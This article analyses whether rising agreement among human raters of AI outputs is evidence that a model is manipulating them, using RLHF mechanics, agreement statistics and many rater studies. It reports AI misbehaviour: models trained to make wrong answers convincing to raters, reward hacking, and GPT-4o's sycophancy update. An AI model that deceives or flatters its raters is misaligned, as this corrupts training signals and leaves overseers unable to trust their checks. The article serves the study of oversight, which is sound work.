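# Why rising agreement among people who rate AI outputs is ambiguous evidence of manipulation

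## What is rater agreement, and why would it be watched for signs of manipulation?

Rater agreement is how often people who judge the same item give the same judgment. In AI development, the items are mostly outputs of language models, such as answers to questions or pieces of code, and the raters are people whom a developer asks to judge them. One ordinary reason to measure agreement is that ratings are unreliable when raters constantly contradict one another. A more speculative reason is that a model more capable than its raters might influence them in ways that no single rater could notice. The influence might show only as convergence, a rise in agreement across the group over time. But agreement also rises for harmless reasons, so an overseer who sees it rise has to work out why.

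### How ratings train and test a model

Ratings shape a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the common version a rater reads a prompt, looks at two responses side by side and picks the better one. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to a large collection of such choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes the usual assumption behind the fit, the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a noisy reading of a real difference in quality. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

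1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and if A leads by two points, it wins about 88 percent of the time. Once the scores fit the raters' choices, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Raters can also judge one output at a time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people how confident they were that an output was correct, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 percent, and counted anything above 50 percent as approval. Approve-or-reject verdicts like these are the simplest to reason about.

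Developers use people's judgments again when they test the finished model. According to the newsletter Interconnects, before a release OpenAI runs automatic tests of capability and safety, has expert testers try prompts and look for odd behaviour, and runs trials with a small set of real users that record thumbs up and thumbs down.

### Why a model could gain by influencing its raters

Wen and colleagues distinguish three things that are easily confused: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes only the score. If people tend to approve a certain kind of error, the reward model learns to score it highly, and training makes it more frequent.

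The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates reward hacking with a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it detects no trash, and so can earn the reward by breaking its own camera. In RLHF, the rater's judgment plays the role of the camera. The textbook also raises the possibility that a model could be "smarter" than the people who label its outputs, in which case raters may mark down good answers that they cannot follow. Raters make both this error and the opposite one, rewarding bad answers, because they cannot check answers beyond some level of difficulty.

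*Institutional AI* (2026) concludes, more harshly, that training on preferences rewards deception wherever a model can trick people into approving, and that nothing in the preference data distinguishes good conduct from learned deception. The first claim follows almost directly from how the training works. The second holds for an overseer who has only the ratings, but someone who also knows the right answers to some of the items is better placed to tell the two apart. A reward for deception also doesn't prove that a model will learn to deceive, though Wen and colleagues found that a standard training pipeline made wrong answers more convincing to raters.

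OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which the company began to withdraw three days later, is a mild public example of approval pulling a model off course. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, had weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check. According to Interconnects, the expert testers had sensed that something was wrong, but the other checks had not flagged a problem. This flattery was crude enough for people to notice within days, and influence that nobody notices is a harder case.

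### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have no settled definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to do X rather than Y but has failed to give her reasons that convince her. He might exaggerate the advantages of X, make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his advice, or nag her. Most philosophical accounts describe such tactics as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning, as trickery that leaves the target with a false belief or a misplaced emotion, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. None of these descriptions fits every case. Nagging involves no trickery, for instance. Dressing well for an interview works on impressions more than on reasons, yet hardly anybody would call it manipulative.

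The accounts do all contrast manipulation with honest persuasion, and this contrast is what matters most for ratings. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning, while honest persuasion gives them good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, from manipulation, which gets around that scrutiny or weakens it. A model persuades honestly when it attaches a correct explanation to its code, so that a rater sees why the code works. Approval goes up in that case, but it also goes up when a model manipulates the rater by inventing evidence for a wrong answer.

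Some cases are hard to place in either category. The encyclopedia's article points out that even accurate information might manipulate people through the choice of what to include, as a model would if it presented only the true facts that favour its own answer. Several of the philosophers it discusses also hold that manipulation requires intention, which is hard to attribute to a trained model. Intention matters little for the study of ratings, because a deceived rater gives the same label even if training merely favoured wording that deceives people.

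### Why a manipulated rater may have nothing to report

Asking raters whether anything improper happened might help detect pressure, since people usually notice nagging or a guilt trip. It is much less effective against trickery, because a rater who has accepted a false claim will sincerely report that the answer was correct. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of, so by their definition a rater who could report the influence would not have been manipulated.

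Experiments suggest that AI can manipulate people without their noticing. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested social questions, some with suggestions from an AI that the researchers had biased. Those writers' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice the bias. In the published version, which Science News covered in March 2026 in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who received the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study with 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions, adds a likely reason. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but they often saw the AI's idea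 before they had finished forming their own.

Those people were writing essays, whereas Wu tested raters. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices, but in 200 cases the page showed them the response they had rejected as though they had chosen it. They missed 91 percent of these swaps. No model was manipulating the raters, so the experiment doesn't measure how often manipulation would succeed, but it does show that when raters report no problem, that is little reassurance that there isn't one.

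Williams-Ceci and colleagues could see the shift because they compared people who had received the biased suggestions with people who had not; no single essay would have revealed it. An overseer might similarly hope to detect manipulation by comparing raters' judgments. Mistakes that come from each rater's own habits and moods tend to scatter, but a common cause, meaning one factor that acts on several raters at once, can push their judgments the same way, so that they become correlated and match more often. To look for this, an overseer needs several judgments of the same item. As Wu notes, the standard pipeline assumes that one judgment per pair of responses is enough, and data collected that way can't be used to measure agreement.

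No AI developer appears to have published an account of monitoring rater agreement for signs of manipulation, so there is no public record of whether it works, though a lab could be doing it internally. The closest published practice is the work of Akbulut and colleagues, who expanded on the manipulation tests that Google DeepMind had reported for its model Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies on questions of public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They counted how often the model used manipulative cues and measured how far people's beliefs and actions changed after talking to it, but they did not measure whether participants came to agree with one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a related audit of how raters' preferences shift over time, but the suspected cause is stress.

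### The same label and the same view

Agreement statistics compare the labels raters give, which can differ from what the raters believe. The encyclopedia's article takes an example from a classic book on medical consent, in which a patient who remains unconvinced that a drug is the best course agrees to take it because refusing would upset the doctor. A record of the decision alone would not distinguish this patient from those the doctor had convinced.

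Like the patient, a rater who suspects that approval is the "correct" verdict may approve despite private doubts. Some of Wu's participants may have sensed the swap without objecting, and their labels would look the same as those of people who sensed nothing. In other tasks, labels aren't meant to express the rater's personal view. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators marked passages in news articles that exploit a reader's mental shortcuts. They followed a codebook and judged how the text would affect a generic reader, so two annotators could agree on every article while holding opposite opinions about the news.

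Convergence of judgments means that raters give the same labels more often, and convergence of beliefs means that they come to hold the same views. An overseer who has only the labels can observe only convergence of judgments, because measuring beliefs takes extra questions. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and then invited them to commit money in line with it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that makes a related distinction, recording whether people recognise manipulative turns in a conversation separately from how often they pick the option the AI steers them towards.

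### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs of judgments on the same item that match. If four of five raters approve an answer and one rejects it, six of the ten pairs match, so raw agreement on that answer is 0.6.

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is very common. Two raters who each approve nearly everything will match most of the time even if neither reads the outputs. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

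kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would match if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they usually do. Kappa is 1 when they always match, 0 when they match only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they match less often.

In Fettach and De Bie's data, two annotators judged whether each of 50 articles used the bandwagon effect, the suggestion that something must be true because many people believe it. They agreed on 45, a raw agreement of 0.90. But the device was rare. One annotator found it in three articles (6 percent) and the other in four (8 percent). By chance alone, they would both say "present" with probability 0.06 × 0.08 and both say "absent" with probability 0.94 × 0.92, which adds up to 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23.

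The figure is so low because the annotators agreed on only one of the six articles that at least one of them marked. One annotator marked three articles and the other marked four, and they disagreed on five, so they must have marked exactly one in common. Their other 44 matches were articles in which neither found anything.

A second category from the same study shows the opposite pattern. One annotator found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, with a kappa of 0.47. Those figures imply that they agreed on 37 articles, eight fewer than for the bandwagon effect, yet kappa is twice as high. All 11 articles that the stricter annotator marked must also be among the other's 24, so the two seem to have recognised the same thing but applied different thresholds for marking it. An overseer who tracked only raw agreement would therefore rank the two categories in the opposite order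 from one who tracked only kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), in which the judges are themselves AI models, reports both measures for this reason.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys other agreement coefficients. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing judgments. Gwet's AC1 uses a different formula for expected agreement that is more stable when a single label dominates. The choice of coefficient can greatly change the result. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators' ratings produced an average alpha of 0.157 but an average of 0.764 on AC2, the weighted version of AC1. A claim that agreement has risen therefore means little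 unless it specifies the measure used.

James also stresses that high agreement on any of these measures shows only that raters are consistent. Consistent raters can all be wrong, so accuracy, or how often a judgment matches the correct answer, needs separate evidence.

### A formula for agreement

A little algebra shows how agreement depends on approval. Suppose that each rater approves a certain item with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters both approve it with probability p × p, and both reject it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Either way they agree, so

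probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

The same expression can be written as ½ + 2(p − ½)², which shows that agreement is lowest, at 0.5, when raters are evenly split, and rises as p moves away from one half in either direction. Agreement is 0.58 at p = 0.7 and 0.82 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so raters who approve an answer nine times in ten agree equally often whether the answer is true or false.

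"Independently" means the raters do not confer or copy one another. A common cause, such as a new instruction or an argument they all read, can still change p for all of them.

The expected agreement in the BAIT calculation has this same form when both annotators have the same rate p, although p there describes a rater's labels across all the articles and here it describes one item. If every item in a set had the same p, observed and expected agreement would be equal, and kappa would be zero however often the raters matched. Approval could then rise from 70 to 90 percent on every item, raising raw agreement from 0.58 to 0.82, while kappa stayed at zero.

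Suppose raters who used to split 70 to 30 on a model's answers now split 90 to 10. Perhaps the answers have improved, and more of them plainly deserve approval. The developer may have issued clearer guidelines that settle borderline cases raters used to decide differently. The raters may have learned from practice or feedback to notice what they once missed. Or the cause may be shared persuasion, in which the same model moves many raters towards the same judgment, whether or not the answer deserves it.

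## What raises agreement when no one is being manipulated?

Agreement can rise without manipulation because of better outputs, clearer guidelines or learning. It can also rise because different people do the rating or because the raters share a habit of judgment. Each of these five causes should also change something else that an overseer can check, such as approval, accuracy or the kind of item affected.

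### Better outputs

When outputs improve, agreement can rise although no rater has changed. Suppose that a test set mixes clear items, which each rater approves with probability 0.95, and borderline items, which each rater approves with probability 0.5. Two raters agree on a clear item with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and on a borderline item with probability 0.5. If 40 percent of the items are clear, raw agreement is

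0.4 × 0.905 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66.

If a better model then raises the share of clear items to 80 percent, raw agreement rises to 0.82. Kappa hardly changes, because approval also rises, from 68 to 86 percent, and raters who approve that often would match more by chance. Expected agreement therefore rises from 0.56 to 0.76.

| Share of clear items | Approval | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
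| 40% | 68% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 77% | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 86% | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.91 | 0 |

Kappa is zero in the last row because every item has the same chance of approval. More generally, if all raters have the same chance of approving a given item and judge independently, the formula for kappa simplifies to

kappa = (variance of the approval probability across items) / (average approval × (1 − average approval)).

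Kappa therefore depends on how sharply raters distinguish some items from others. In this example, kappa peaks at about 0.28, when roughly 70 percent of the items are clear, and then falls while raw agreement keeps rising.

*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use what they remember of a person's preferences, reports a result close to the last row. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5 percent of the pairs, but kappa was 0.

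If agreement rose because the outputs got better, approval should rise too, and so should the share of correct answers on questions whose answers the developer knows. When the same raters rate old outputs again, they should agree no more than they did before.

However, better outputs don't always raise agreement. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers scored model responses from 1 to 5, with two people scoring each response. They agreed most often on responses that deserved the lowest score, and less often as the deserved score rose. People can usually tell when a response is bad, but they differ over what makes one excellent. Raters could therefore agree less as a model improves from plainly bad answers to fairly good ones.

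*FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of how models handle Persian idioms and proverbs, gives a similar explanation for its results. Two native speakers labelled each output as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed on 94.0 percent of the outputs of Qwen3-235B, which hallucinated often, and on 91.5 percent of those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model on this test. The paper attributes the gap to stronger models producing more borderline cases. But kappa was higher for GPT-4.1 (0.84) than for Qwen3-235B (0.58). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 86 percent agreement on the Qwen outputs and 47 percent on the GPT-4.1 outputs. The great majority of the Qwen outputs must have received the same label, which is enough to explain the high raw agreement even if both models produced equally many borderline cases.

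Raters comparing two responses agree more often when the gap in quality is larger. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of two points gives the better response an 88 percent chance of winning, so two raters agree 79 percent of the time. With a lead of half a point, they agree only 53 percent of the time. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found this pattern when people compared long AI-written answers to research questions. They agreed less when the systems were close in quality, and substantially more when the comparison covered only a strong, a middling and a weak system. A developer who pairs up responses from a single improving model may therefore see agreement fall as both responses become good. Adding a weak model to the comparison would raise it again.

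### Clearer guidelines

James gives the conventional reading of agreement statistics, which is that high agreement suggests clear guidelines, while low agreement may point to vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task. Guidelines raise agreement by replacing annotators' individual standards with a shared one. For example, in the news articles Fettach and De Bie studied, a rule about how strong negativity bias must be to count could have made most of the two annotators' labels match without changing what either of them saw in the text.

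Detailed guidelines can raise agreement by a large amount. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment in which three groups of 20 people judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Researchers encouraged one group to give their own opinions, and agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. A second group received detailed guidelines and a question that discouraged subjectivity, and kappa was 0.78. The third group received the same question as the second but only a short definition of hate speech, and kappa was 0.15. Asking people to apply a standard evidently didn't raise agreement until the standard was detailed enough to decide actual cases. No model influenced the raters, yet the gap between the groups is larger than most rises an overseer is likely to see.

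Outside an experiment, guidelines usually change along with other things. For *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators classified learners' mistakes in three batches, and between batches they discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They chose the same error type for 63 percent of the first batch, 69 percent of the second and 76 percent of the third. Both were co-authors of the study, so they were learning each other's habits as well as writing the rules. The best evidence that the wording itself mattered is that agreement on which words to highlight, a separate part of the task, rose most right after they rewrote the section on highlighting.

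An overseer can check whether new guidelines explain a rise in agreement. If they do, the rise should begin when raters receive them and be concentrated in the cases they cover. It should also appear when those raters judge other models' outputs, but not among raters who still use the old guidelines.

People's answers depend on the form of the task as well as on the written rules. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) reports an experiment in which people judged the offensiveness or emotion of short texts under ten versions of the instructions. Changing the set of labels or their format shifted people's answers, while typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected people less than they affected language models. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports that labels for hate speech depended on whether two questions appeared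 on one screen or on two.

Changes like these can alter the labels while barely changing agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of model responses in two formats. In one, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better response and said by how much. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for separate ratings and 0.43 for choices. But each person's answers in the two formats implied the same preference only 60 percent of the time, and only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. A developer who switches formats therefore can't treat the old and new agreement figures as one continuous series, even if they are close.

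Agreement can also rise without manipulation when a developer changes what counts as a match. The Korean raters gave exactly the same score 52 percent of the time and scores one point apart another 31 percent. Counting one-point differences as agreement would raise the figure to 83 percent without any new ratings.

### How a rubric can make raters wrong together

A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, makes raters consistent with the rubric, but it makes them accurate only if the criteria are right. Suppose half of the raters approve a wrong answer that has many citations. Their agreement is 0.5, and half of their verdicts are correct. The developer then issues a rubric that rewards answers for citing sources. Every rater follows it conscientiously, and 95 percent approve the answer. Agreement rises to 0.905, while the share of correct verdicts falls to 5 percent.

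*RubricBench* (2026) measured how poor rubrics affect accuracy. People choosing between two responses picked the right one 92.0 percent of the time when they used rubrics written by people, and did worse with rubrics generated by a Gemini model. When a Gemini model was the judge, its accuracy fell similarly, from 83.0 percent to 54.0 percent, which is little better than guessing. These results don't establish that people agreed more under the bad rubrics. A bad rubric may confuse people, in which case agreement would fall too.

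An ambiguous passage in the guidelines can lead raters to make the same mistake as easily as a false criterion can. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared labels from experts, students, paid online workers and a language model, and found that annotators had systematically misread parts of the guidelines. If most raters misread an instruction in the same way, their labels will agree, and the instruction will look clear to an overseer who has only the labels.

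### Learning

Raters can also agree more because they get better at the job. With only two possible verdicts, the agreement formula works for accuracy just as it does for approval, so training that raises accuracy from 75 to 90 percent raises agreement from 0.63 to 0.82. An overseer who suspects learning should therefore expect accuracy to have risen along with agreement.

Agreement can fall before it rises as raters learn. If only 20 percent of raters judge a tricky item correctly at first, agreement starts at 0.68 because most of them make the same mistake. It falls to 0.50 when half of them judge the item correctly, and returns to 0.68 when 80 percent do.

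*The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) is one of the few studies to measure both agreement and accuracy before and after a training meeting. Graduate students in political science divided contributions to a citizen consultation into passages and classified each passage as a statement, a premise or a solution. Partway through, most of them attended the meeting. Afterwards they divided the texts more similarly, and the average on WindowDiff, a measure of mismatch, fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Median accuracy in classifying passages rose from 0.63 to 0.77, but mean accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, so the improvement was uneven, and some results must have stayed poor or become worse. The study had no comparison group that skipped the meeting, so it is unclear how much of the change came from practice alone.

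Practice alone may do little to raise agreement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others, and then the first 30 again. They could ask questions after the first round, but nobody discussed how to label particular texts. By the end they worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6, and felt more certain of their answers. They kept only about 65 percent of their original technique labels. Yet agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, only rose from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference small enough to be chance. It rose a little among psychologists and communication experts (0.383 to 0.405), but not among the others.

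The study had no correct labels for comparison, so it can't show whether the new judgments were better. Markiewicz and colleagues did find that a language model given 30 of the later examples identified techniques slightly better than one given 30 of the earlier examples. But they scored the model against other labels by the same annotators, so the result may reflect consistency more than correctness. The study is useful to an overseer because it found that people can gain experience and confidence without agreeing more. If agreement rises sharply among raters who receive no feedback, more practice is a weak explanation.

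An older study shows that learning can be hard to distinguish from selection. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 145 online workers marked the names of diseases in summaries of medical papers. Researchers scored them from 0 to 1, combining the share of real mentions they found with the share of their marks that were right. The average was 0.764 for all workers and 0.791 for those who had completed at least a hundred summaries. Practice may have improved their work, or people who were good at the task may have carried on while others gave up. Tracking each worker's scores over time would help to separate the two explanations.

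### Changes in who rates

Agreement can rise without any rater changing their mind if the group's membership changes. Suppose seven of ten raters approve an answer and three reject it. Of the 45 pairs of raters, 24 agree, so raw agreement is 0.53. If the developer drops two of the three who rejected it, 21 of the remaining 28 pairs agree, and raw agreement rises to 0.75.

Some raters click through without reading, so developers have good reason to remove them. The usual filters flag people whose answers differ from everyone else's. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested a range of these filters on subjective tasks and found that they often removed people who disagreed instead of people who were careless. Every filter tested moved the average label further from its true value once it removed more than about 5 percent of raters. Careless raters also answered less randomly than the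 filters were designed to expect. Most gave answers that could not be told apart from those of genuine raters, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Two raters who approve everything agree perfectly, so this kind of carelessness can raise agreement, and a filter that flags disagreement may miss it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined what happens when raters are selected for self-consistency. Such selection makes sense because raters can be erratic. In one of their datasets, a single person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, about 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers measured each person's consistency by comparing how much their scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with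 how much they varied across random sets of their ratings. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, though the paper presents them as the shift that filtering causes. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The paper's simulation drew five raters for each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the consistent half, but 11 also changed when all five came from the inconsistent half. So some of the changes come from narrowing the group at all, whichever half remains. The measure of consistency is also questionable, because prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, and a rater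 who carefully separates mild cases from severe ones will look inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues tracked ratings and verdicts but did not report agreement between raters before and after filtering. Their study therefore supports the claim that a developer can change the results by changing whose judgments count, but it does not show whether the remaining raters agreed more.

Removing the items raters disagree on most has a more predictable effect, since taking out disagreement is nearly guaranteed to raise agreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the tenth of separate ratings on which two annotators differed most, kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70. Dropping 13 percent of the choices in the same way raised it from 0.43 to 0.72. They disclosed the filtering and suggested it as a way to prepare cleaner training data. But if a pipeline filters automatically, an overseer who sees only the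 filtered data might mistake the increase for a change in the raters.

The group of raters can also change without any filter. Beck cites an experiment in which people whose first language was not English labelled fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did, so recruiting in a different country could shift both the labels and how often they match. Calculating agreement for the same raters on the same kinds of items throughout addresses all of these cases. If the rise disappears, it came from the change in the group or in the items.

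### Shared shortcuts

Raters who have no time to check an answer may judge it by features that are easy to see, such as its length, layout or confident tone. If they all rely on the same feature, they will make similar mistakes, where raters using different features would make different ones. They then agree for a reason that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

Ghafouri and colleagues' data on harmful prompts contain an example of each. They compared pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In one pair, about finding weaknesses in software, 22 percent of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but they disagreed about which was worse, so the averages were almost the same, 48 and 49. In another pair, about overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor, 24 percent scored the versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were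 80 and 65, so the wording had pushed people mostly in one direction. The comparison rests on one researcher's judgment that the prompts in each pair were equivalent, and "ignoring alarms" may reasonably strike people as worse than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". If that judgment is right, though, many raters were responding to the same surface feature even though no model had put it there to influence them.

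Shortcuts can also spread from one rater to another. Beck's review describes online forums where paid annotators exchange ways to work faster, which undermines the assumption that they judge independently. Even without contact, raters may drift in the same direction. In one of Beck's experiments, people became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on. Such a drift raises agreement when the label it favors was already the more common one.

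Something similar happens among AI judges, though it isn't evidence about people. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three language models score texts that 32 other models had written for 100 writing tasks. One text was a pitch to investors for a private tutoring company in China. All three judges scored it above 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting, but overlooked that China had banned such businesses in 2021. When each judge had to set out relevant subject knowledge and write its own rubric before scoring, one gave the pitch 3.7, another gave it 6.5, and the third still gave it 9.9. Across all the texts by DeepSeek-R1, one of the 32 models, the average correlation between the judges' scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

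Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from shared attention to surface polish. The tutoring pitch fits that account well, but the correlation may also have fallen because the judges were now using different rubrics. In the researchers' follow-up, the correlation was about 0.24 when each judge wrote its own rubric, and about 0.62 when all the judges used the same five headings, such as content and style, but still wrote their own criteria. The researchers therefore attribute 62 percent of the agreement to the shared structure of the rubric. Subject knowledge also raised agreement in education and academic writing, which have established professional standards. The researchers had no scores from human experts, so they can't tell which set of judgments was more accurate.

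With human raters, a shared shortcut is the hardest of these causes to distinguish from manipulation. It involves no manipulation until training starts to exploit it, for example by making more answers sound confident. Agreement then rises because of what the model does, even though the raters had the weakness from the start. An overseer can test for such a shortcut by changing an answer's style but not its content. If most raters' verdicts move the same way, they are relying on the style, whether or not training produced that style.

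## How much agreement can one model's suggestions create?

People can also come to agree because they have all seen the same model's suggestions. Several research teams have measured this effect by having people label material with and without labels suggested by an AI model. These suggestions come with no supporting arguments, but people still tend to follow them. Researchers usually attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible.

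Anchoring can create agreement even when the suggestions are worthless. Suppose people have no idea which labels apply to a text, so they say yes to each label half the time. Two people then agree half the time, and kappa is 0. Now suppose a model marks a random half of the labels as applicable. If people copy the model's answer half the time and guess otherwise, they say yes to 75 percent of the marked labels and 25 percent of the others. Agreement rises to 0.625 and kappa to 0.25. If they copy the model 80 percent of the time, agreement reaches 0.82 and kappa 0.64. Correcting for chance doesn't remove this agreement, because the shared suggestions push people toward the same answer on each label.

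### People moved towards the model's labels

The most thorough test is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), which collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Most of the work used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators read a quote and ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Employers" if the speaker's workplace had influenced a health decision.

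GPT-4 had labelled the quotes in advance. One group of annotators saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels below the quote as "suggested tags", and a third saw the same tags with a note that they came from AI. For a fourth group, the researchers highlighted GPT-4's labels in the list of options. Each person belonged to one group, and five people from each group labelled each quote.

A screenshot in the paper shows how a suggestion can be plausible and still doubtful. The speaker praises a place for its children's activities and for giving people jobs, and GPT-4 suggests the label "Employers". But the label's definition requires a health decision, and the speaker doesn't mention one. An annotator who remembers only the label's name could easily accept the suggestion.

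The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also chose, by the minimum number of the five annotators who had to choose a label for it to count. The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

| Annotators who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

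The highest figure for all five, 38 percent, came from the group that saw highlighted labels. Llama 3.1 70B, a different model, had a similar influence. When annotators saw its suggestions as text, a majority chose 65 percent of them.

For each quote, Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five annotators chose, then averaged those shares. This average rose from 8 to 38 percent. They describe the increase as a rise in full agreement among the annotators, but their measure is narrower and does not give the share of quotes on which all five agreed.

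The distinction matters because five people who all reject a label agree perfectly, yet the formula counts that label as no overlap. Without suggestions, two or fewer annotators chose 60 percent of GPT-4's labels. If nobody chose any of those labels, two annotators would have agreed 84 percent of the time across all of GPT-4's labels, but if exactly two people chose each of them, only 48 percent of the time. The same calculation with the highest figures in the right-hand column gives 68 to 76 percent, so based on the published numbers, agreement could have risen a lot or even fallen.

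Agreement most likely rose modestly. If annotators were split over many of the labels that a majority accepted, they were probably split over many of the others too. If the labels without a majority were divided equally between those chosen by nobody, one person and two people, agreement would have risen from 0.64 to 0.72, far less than the jump in overlap suggests. The experiment is strong evidence that people moved towards the model, but weaker evidence of how much more they agreed with one another.

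### Knowing the source made little difference

Telling annotators that the tags came from AI barely changed what they did. Their overlap with GPT-4 stayed within the ranges in the table, and they found the suggestions about as helpful as the other groups did. So an overseer can't assume that raters will discount a suggestion because they know a model made it. But the note didn't warn annotators that the tags might be wrong, and such a warning could have had more effect.

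The annotators do not seem to have followed the suggestions just to finish sooner. Those who saw the tags as text took about 78 seconds per quote, compared with 54 for those without suggestions, although an extra question about how helpful the tags were may explain part of the difference. People with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on simple comprehension checks. Raters who agree and feel confident may therefore still be repeating a model's suggestions.

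### When the model helps to write its own answer key

Researchers often score a model on a labelling task against the majority votes of human annotators. If those annotators have seen the model's answers, the evaluation becomes circular.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found). Suppose a model assigns 100 labels to a set of quotes, and unaided people write a key that also has 100 labels, 47 of which match the model's. Precision and recall are both 0.47, so F1 is also 0.47. New people then label the same quotes with the model's answers in view. They accept 32 more of the model's labels and leave out 32 that unaided people would have chosen. The new key still has 100 labels, but 79 now match, so F1 is 0.79. The model's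 answers haven't changed, and its score has risen only because people saw those answers while writing the key.

The numbers in this example come from Schroeder and colleagues. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the key from unaided annotators and 0.79 against the key from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the key came from annotators who had seen Llama's suggestions. The effect varied by label. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "Health Education & Support" but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of the future after the pandemic, probably because unaided annotators had already labeled those quotes much as GPT-4 did.

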